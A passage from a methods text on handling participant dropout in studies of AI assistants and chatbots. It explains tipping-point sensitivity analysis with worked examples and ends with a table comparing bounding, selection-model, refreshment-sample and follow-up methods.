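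Some tipping points fall outside the range of possible responses. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared ratings of AI facilitators for group tasks in two studies and found that people in the second study rated theirs as less productive. To reverse this result, the missing responses in the second study would have had to average 5.65 on a scale that ends at 5. This rules out dropout as the explanation, but the comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two groups could still explain the result.

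Researchers who have used weighting can test their estimate in a similar way. They start from the weighted estimate and assume that people who left did worse than similar people who stayed by some amount d. If 30% of people are missing, the overall average falls by 0.3 × d. An average saving of 1.2 hours would disappear only if the leavers saved 4 hours less than similar stayers. Trials need a separate d for each group, because an assistant may change who leaves.

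A sensitivity analysis for dropout has to vary its assumptions about the people who dropped out of the study. Zhang and colleagues ran their analysis of companion chatbot use and well-being with and without the respondents who had stopped using chatbots. All the significant indirect links between chatbot use and well-being stayed significant and kept the same direction. This is good evidence that the results did not depend on how the study treated respondents who had stopped using chatbots. But most of the original participants never answered the second survey, and removing more respondents cannot show how those people would have answered.

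The calculation gives a tipping point but cannot show whether the leavers had reached it. To judge that, researchers need outside evidence such as telemetry, earlier answers or a few follow-up interviews. They should also decide which differences they consider plausible before they see the tipping point, so that they aren't tempted to dismiss an inconvenient value as implausible.

### Choosing a method

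The methods work best together. For example, a trial could randomise payments for its final survey, follow up a random subset of the people who still do not answer, and report bounds on its estimates to account for any data still missing.

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Outcomes of those who stayed, the number missing, and the lowest and highest possible outcomes | None about why people left | Yes-or-no outcomes with little dropout |
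| Lee's trimming bounds | A randomised trial with response rates for each group | Assignment moves response in one direction only | Trials with similar response rates, when the effect on always-responders is of interest |
| Trimming both groups (Zhang and Rubin) | A randomised trial with response rates that add up to well over 100% | None about the direction of dropout | Trials in which AI may keep some people in and drive others out |
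| Heckman's selection model | Something that affects response but not the outcome, such as randomised payments | Unrecorded influences follow bell curves | A single estimate for everyone, when payments or reminders clearly change response |
| Refreshment sample | A list of everyone who started, and a new random sample from it | The new people answer, and earlier surveys did not change behaviour | Finding how common something is among everyone who started |
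| Follow-up of a random subset | Contact details for those who left, and money to reach them | Nearly everyone selected answers | Studies with heavy dropout that can still reach those who left |
| Sensitivity analysis | Outcomes of those who stayed and the number missing | A judgement about which differences are plausible | Testing whether a conclusion survives when researchers can collect no more data |
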